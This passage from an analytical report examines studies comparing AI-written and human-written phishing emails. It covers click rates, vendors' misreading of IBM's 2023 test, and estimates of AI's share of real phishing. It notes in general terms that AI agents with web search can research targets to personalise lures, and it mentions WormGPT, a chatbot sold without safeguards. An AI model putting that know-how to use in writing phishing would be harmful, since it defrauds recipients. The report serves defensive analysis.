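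Two other findings support the experiments on email. KSL reports that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to get a click as those from a generic organisation. Participants correctly identified whether a human or AI had written a message only 52% of the time, little better than guessing. Carruthers had found ChatGPT's email cold and robotic, but these participants evidently could not rely on such an impression to identify AI-written messages.

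### Whether AI has overtaken human writers

Hoxhunt repeated its comparison and makes the clearest claim of a change over time. *AI-Powered Spear Phishing Can Now Outperform Human Attackers* (Sjouwerman, 2025) reports that AI was 31% less effective than humans in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. The 31% is the gap between the 2023 rates, 2.9% for AI and 4.2% for humans, as a share of the human rate. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, AI's 24% lead would be a gap of only 1 percentage point.

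Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2023 it tested emails that ChatGPT wrote from a brief, but in 2025 it tested AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The improvement may therefore come from better models, a better system built around them, or both.

Other evidence also suggests that AI-written phishing is improving. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% the year before, though they were rating their own systems' output. The large human lead at TU Braunschweig does not contradict this trend, because the models there were much smaller than the best available. No experiment described here tested a model released in 2026, so the published results probably understate what current AI can do.

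### Why the click rates do not line up

The table gives the results of the experiments that measured actual clicks and published separate rates for human and AI emails.

| Study | Recipients | AI | Human emails | AI emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, 2023 | 53,127 users of its training | ChatGPT before GPT-4 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 recruits | GPT-4 | 69–79% | 30–44% |
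| Bethany and colleagues, 2024 | 9,129 university employees | GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 recruits | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026, generic | University employees | GPT-4o | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026, personalised | University employees | Small open models | 24.2% | 10.4% |

In the last column, AI phishing appears to get much better, then worse, then better again, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Ordinary phishing emails, which involved no new AI writing, had a click rate of 19–28% among the recruits of 2023, 12% among those of 2024 and 4.1% among employees at TU Braunschweig. The recruits had agreed to receive emails from researchers, while the employees had been through training and knew that a test was coming. Hoxhunt found a similar effect in its own data, where more than 14% of less trained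 users clicked, compared with 2% to 4% of experienced ones.

Differences in lures also make the rates hard to compare across experiments. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, two emails by the same writer could differ by 17 points. The experiments also used different models and counted differently, with some including undelivered emails or inactive recipients and others excluding them. Only the human and AI rates within one row share the same setting, and even there the emails may differ in more than who wrote them. IBM's 14% and 11% are therefore not a benchmark for later models. If a new AI email had a 20% click rate at another company, the reason could be a better writer, a better lure or a less careful workforce.

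## How the result was used and what real attackers were doing

### The advice IBM drew from the test

IBM ended its post with five recommendations: call the sender when in doubt, stop expecting phishing emails to contain bad grammar, add phone scams to staff training, strengthen access controls, and keep adapting. Only the advice on grammar follows directly from the test. ChatGPT's email was fluent and 11% of recipients clicked on it, so correct English doesn't show that an email is safe.

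IBM also advised training staff to be wary of long emails, saying that AI often writes at length. The test's only evidence for this was one long email. IBM did not compare longer and shorter versions, and an email's length is easy to change. Carruthers later undercut the advice when she said, in her article with Kosinski, that AI was helping attackers make their messages "more succinct".

The advice on phone scams comes from X-Force Red's earlier campaigns, in which follow-up calls tripled the click rate. The ChatGPT test involved no calls.

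Calling the sender would probably have exposed both emails, since each posed as a message from inside the company. Employees need to look up the number themselves, though, because the one in the email may belong to the attacker. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, found that phishing emails about invoices increasingly push the victim towards offline contact, such as a phone call. In a public collection of older phishing emails, the share of invoice emails that did this rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

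Access controls limit the damage after someone clicks. The test supports using them, since both emails had click rates above 10% at a company that tested its staff every month, but it did not measure how well they work. They also need updating, because device-code phishing gets round traditional identity checks. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports a 1,380% increase in this technique from the second half of 2025 to the first four months of 2026, based on figures from the security company Huntress.

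Most of the advice on IBM's list would have been sensible without the test, so it is still useful. In August 2026 Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* told journalists that AI had made phishing more common and more effective, but that the core defences still applied.

### How others retold the numbers

Two days after IBM's post, the training company KnowBe4 published Sjouwerman (2023), *Human-Crafted Phishing Emails Only Three Percent More Successful Than AI-Generated Ones*, on its blog. Like TechRepublic, Sjouwerman mistook a gap of 3 percentage points for 3%, so the headline made a modest human lead look negligible.

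Adaptive Security's *How AI Is Changing Phishing Attacks* (2026), a guide from another company that sells training, reports the result backwards. It says the AI email in IBM's test "deceived targets more effectively" than the human one.

The guide also exaggerates what the time figures show. It attributes a cost reduction of up to 99% to X-Force Red, but Carruthers's post gave no costs. Five minutes is 99.5% less than 16 hours, so Adaptive Security may have presented the time saving as a cost saving. The guide also claims that researching a target used to take 16 hours and now takes five minutes. In IBM's test, ChatGPT did no research on the target, and the 16 hours went into an email for a whole company. The guide itself cites another study in which researching one person by hand took about 23 minutes.

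### How IBM reused its own figures

IBM's article by Kosinski and Carruthers repeats the times for the ChatGPT and human emails but adds that research on targets accounts for much of the 16 hours. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) omits that qualification and presents the saving as a general finding about generative AI. IBM then claims that the new report "shows the impact", citing attackers' use of AI in 16% of the breaches studied.

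IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025 is based on interviews with managers at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It did not measure how long attackers took to write their emails, and it had no earlier figure to compare because this was the first year the research covered AI-driven attacks. Of the breaches involving AI, 37% involved AI-generated phishing or similar messages, which is about 6% of all the breaches, or roughly 36 of the 600.

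It is also unclear how the managers knew which attacks had used AI. In the Brigham Young University study of text messages, participants were little better than chance at telling whether a human or an AI had written a message. The AI attacks also didn't stand out by cost, averaging $4.49 million compared with $4.44 million for all breaches.

Kalfar (2025) soon repeated the claim in *IBM Data Breach Report 2025*, an article for the email security company Abnormal, listing the fall from 16 hours to five minutes among the IBM report's key insights. Nothing in the article indicated that the figures came from a blog post almost two years old.

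The comparison does not appear in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which summarises the next year's report. According to the summary, AI-driven attacks rose by 56% and added an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. That rise would take the share from 16% to about 25%, but it is not entirely clear what the share is a percentage of. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) refers to malicious breaches in its headline, but its text gives 22% as the share of UK organisations that reported such attacks. The choice of base makes a large difference, because only about half of all breaches in the 2025 report were malicious.

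### What attackers were doing in 2023

When IBM published its test, its researchers had not seen attackers use generative AI widely, though they had seen criminals advertise tools such as WormGPT, a chatbot sold without the usual safeguards. These advertisements suggested that some attackers were experimenting with AI.

Carruthers told TechRepublic that attackers were "highly effective at phishing even without generative AI" and had little reason to invest in it. She also estimated that AI could save them nearly two days per email, but that applies only to attackers who would otherwise spend two days on research and writing. A criminal who sends one template to thousands of people has much less to gain, though AI might improve the English.

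### How researchers estimate AI's share

Studies of real AI-written phishing are scarce. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 core studies of LLM-written phishing and listed only one as being about its traits "in the wild". Hao, Tran and colleagues worked with the email security company Barracuda on that study, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), which examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the company had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

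To tell whether AI or people had written attackers' emails, the researchers used three detectors, programs that look for patterns more common in AI text than in human text. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they assumed that people had written practically everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any older email that a detector flagged therefore counted as a false alarm, which gave them a false positive rate. They also tested the detectors on AI emails they had generated themselves.

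The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote, because it includes false alarms and leaves out AI emails that the detector missed. If f is the share flagged, a the false positive rate and s the share of AI emails that the detector catches, the true share p is:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of emails and has a false positive rate of 1%. If it catches 80% of AI emails, the true share is about 14%. If it catches only 50%, the true share is about 22%. (These inputs are invented to show the method.)

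Old emails can establish the detector's false positive rate, but not the share of AI-written emails it catches. The researchers estimated that share from AI emails they generated themselves, and attackers may use different models or rewrite the output. The false positive rate can also change if people's writing has changed since 2022. In the example, a false positive rate of 5% instead of 1% would cut the estimate of AI-written emails from 14% to about 9%.

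Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a payment. Most coverage led with the spam figure, but spam includes ordinary unwanted advertising. Business email compromise is closer to targeted phishing, though neither category matches IBM's test, in which ordinary staff received emails asking them to click a link. Both estimates cover only emails that Barracuda caught, so the true shares are higher if AI helps emails get past filters.

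### Estimates from 4% to 86%

Later figures vary much more. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* puts AI's share of reported threats at 1% to 4% before it jumped to 56% in December 2025 and fell to 40% in January 2026. KnowBe4 found some use of AI in nearly 86% of campaigns over six months, according to The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026).

| Source | What it counted | Period | Share involving AI |
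|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam | April 2025 | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise | April 2025 | At least 14% |
| IBM | Breaches involving AI-generated phishing or similar messages | March 2024 to February 2025 | About 6% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported threats | Before December 2025 | 1–4% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported threats | December 2025 | 56% |
| KnowBe4, in The Register | Campaigns with any use of AI | Six months to April 2026 | Nearly 86% |

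The figures differ largely because the sources counted different things. KnowBe4 might count an attacker who uses AI only to translate a sentence or build a fake website, while Hao's team might not, because its detectors examined the text of emails. Hoxhunt's jump is harder to explain. It may reflect a very sudden adoption of AI by attackers, a few large campaigns, or a change in Hoxhunt's method. KnowBe4 and Hoxhunt both sell phishing training, so they benefit if customers see AI phishing as a growing threat. The estimate by Hao's team is the best documented, but it stops at April 2025, and the trend in the other figures suggests that AI's share has grown since then.

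### Better English more than new tactics

The emails the detectors flagged were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical errors, which supports IBM's advice on grammar. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks, much as marketers do in A/B tests. But the AI emails were no more urgent in tone than the human ones, and Barracuda concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to polish their writing, whereas in IBM's test ChatGPT helped choose the whole approach.

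Park and colleagues did not estimate how many emails AI had written, but their data are another check on whether tactics had changed. They compared 2.9 million phishing emails that organisations had reported between June 2025 and June 2026 with the older collection. In every year from 2015 to 2025, more than 90% of emails about a problem with the recipient's account asked the recipient to click a link, though the wording changed from full mailboxes to deleted photos and cloud storage. Invoice emails moved to phone calls, which shows that tactics can change quickly, but nothing in the study links that change to AI.

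IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) came to a similar view. It found that in 2025 AI had not changed attackers' basic methods but had made attackers much faster and helped them run social engineering on a larger scale. This is a clear change from 2023, although the report's executive summary gives no figure for it. IBM reported that exploiting software vulnerabilities was the most common way into the organisations X-Force helped in 2025, accounting for 40% of incidents. In 2021 the most common way in had been phishing, at 41%.

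### What changed Carruthers's mind

By about 2025 Carruthers was more worried than after the test. She told Kosinski that with very few prompts a model could write "a phishing message meant just for me", and called this terrifying. This ability was close to the condition she had set in 2022 for AI to threaten her job.

Two technical changes lay behind this. Many models could now search the web while answering, so they were no longer limited to their training data and what the user typed in. AI agents could also use what they found to decide what to do next. In IBM's test, a model with web access could have found the blog post about the wellness programme by itself. Czybik and colleagues later showed that this kind of automated research raises click rates.

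She was concerned about what models could do, but according to the same article, security experts had not yet detected malicious AI agents in meaningful numbers.

Carruthers also changed her advice, recommending more frequent training built around the attacks a company actually receives, and more care about what the company publishes. Job adverts, for example, can reveal who reports to whom and which suppliers a company uses. IBM's test supports this advice better than it supports most of the original five points, because the human-written email was based on public information.

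The article also advises staff to be suspicious of a significant request made with intense emotion. This advice would have helped little against the wellness survey, which politely asked recipients to spend a few minutes on it by Friday.

### Use is not success

IBM's experiment could show that people click on phishing emails written by ChatGPT, but not whether criminals would send them. Studies of real emails show that attackers do use AI, more for bulk spam than for targeted fraud. These studies cannot show whether AI made an attack succeed, because nobody knows whether a human-written email would have worked just as well.

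Breach trends don't settle whether AI makes phishing more effective either. CIO Dive reports that in Verizon's 2025 study of more than 22,000 security incidents, AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in a year while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable. AI may have made little difference, or it may have made phishing more persuasive while filters and training improved enough to offset it. The higher cost of AI-driven breaches in IBM's 2026 report is also ambiguous, because attackers who use AI may be more capable or choose richer targets.
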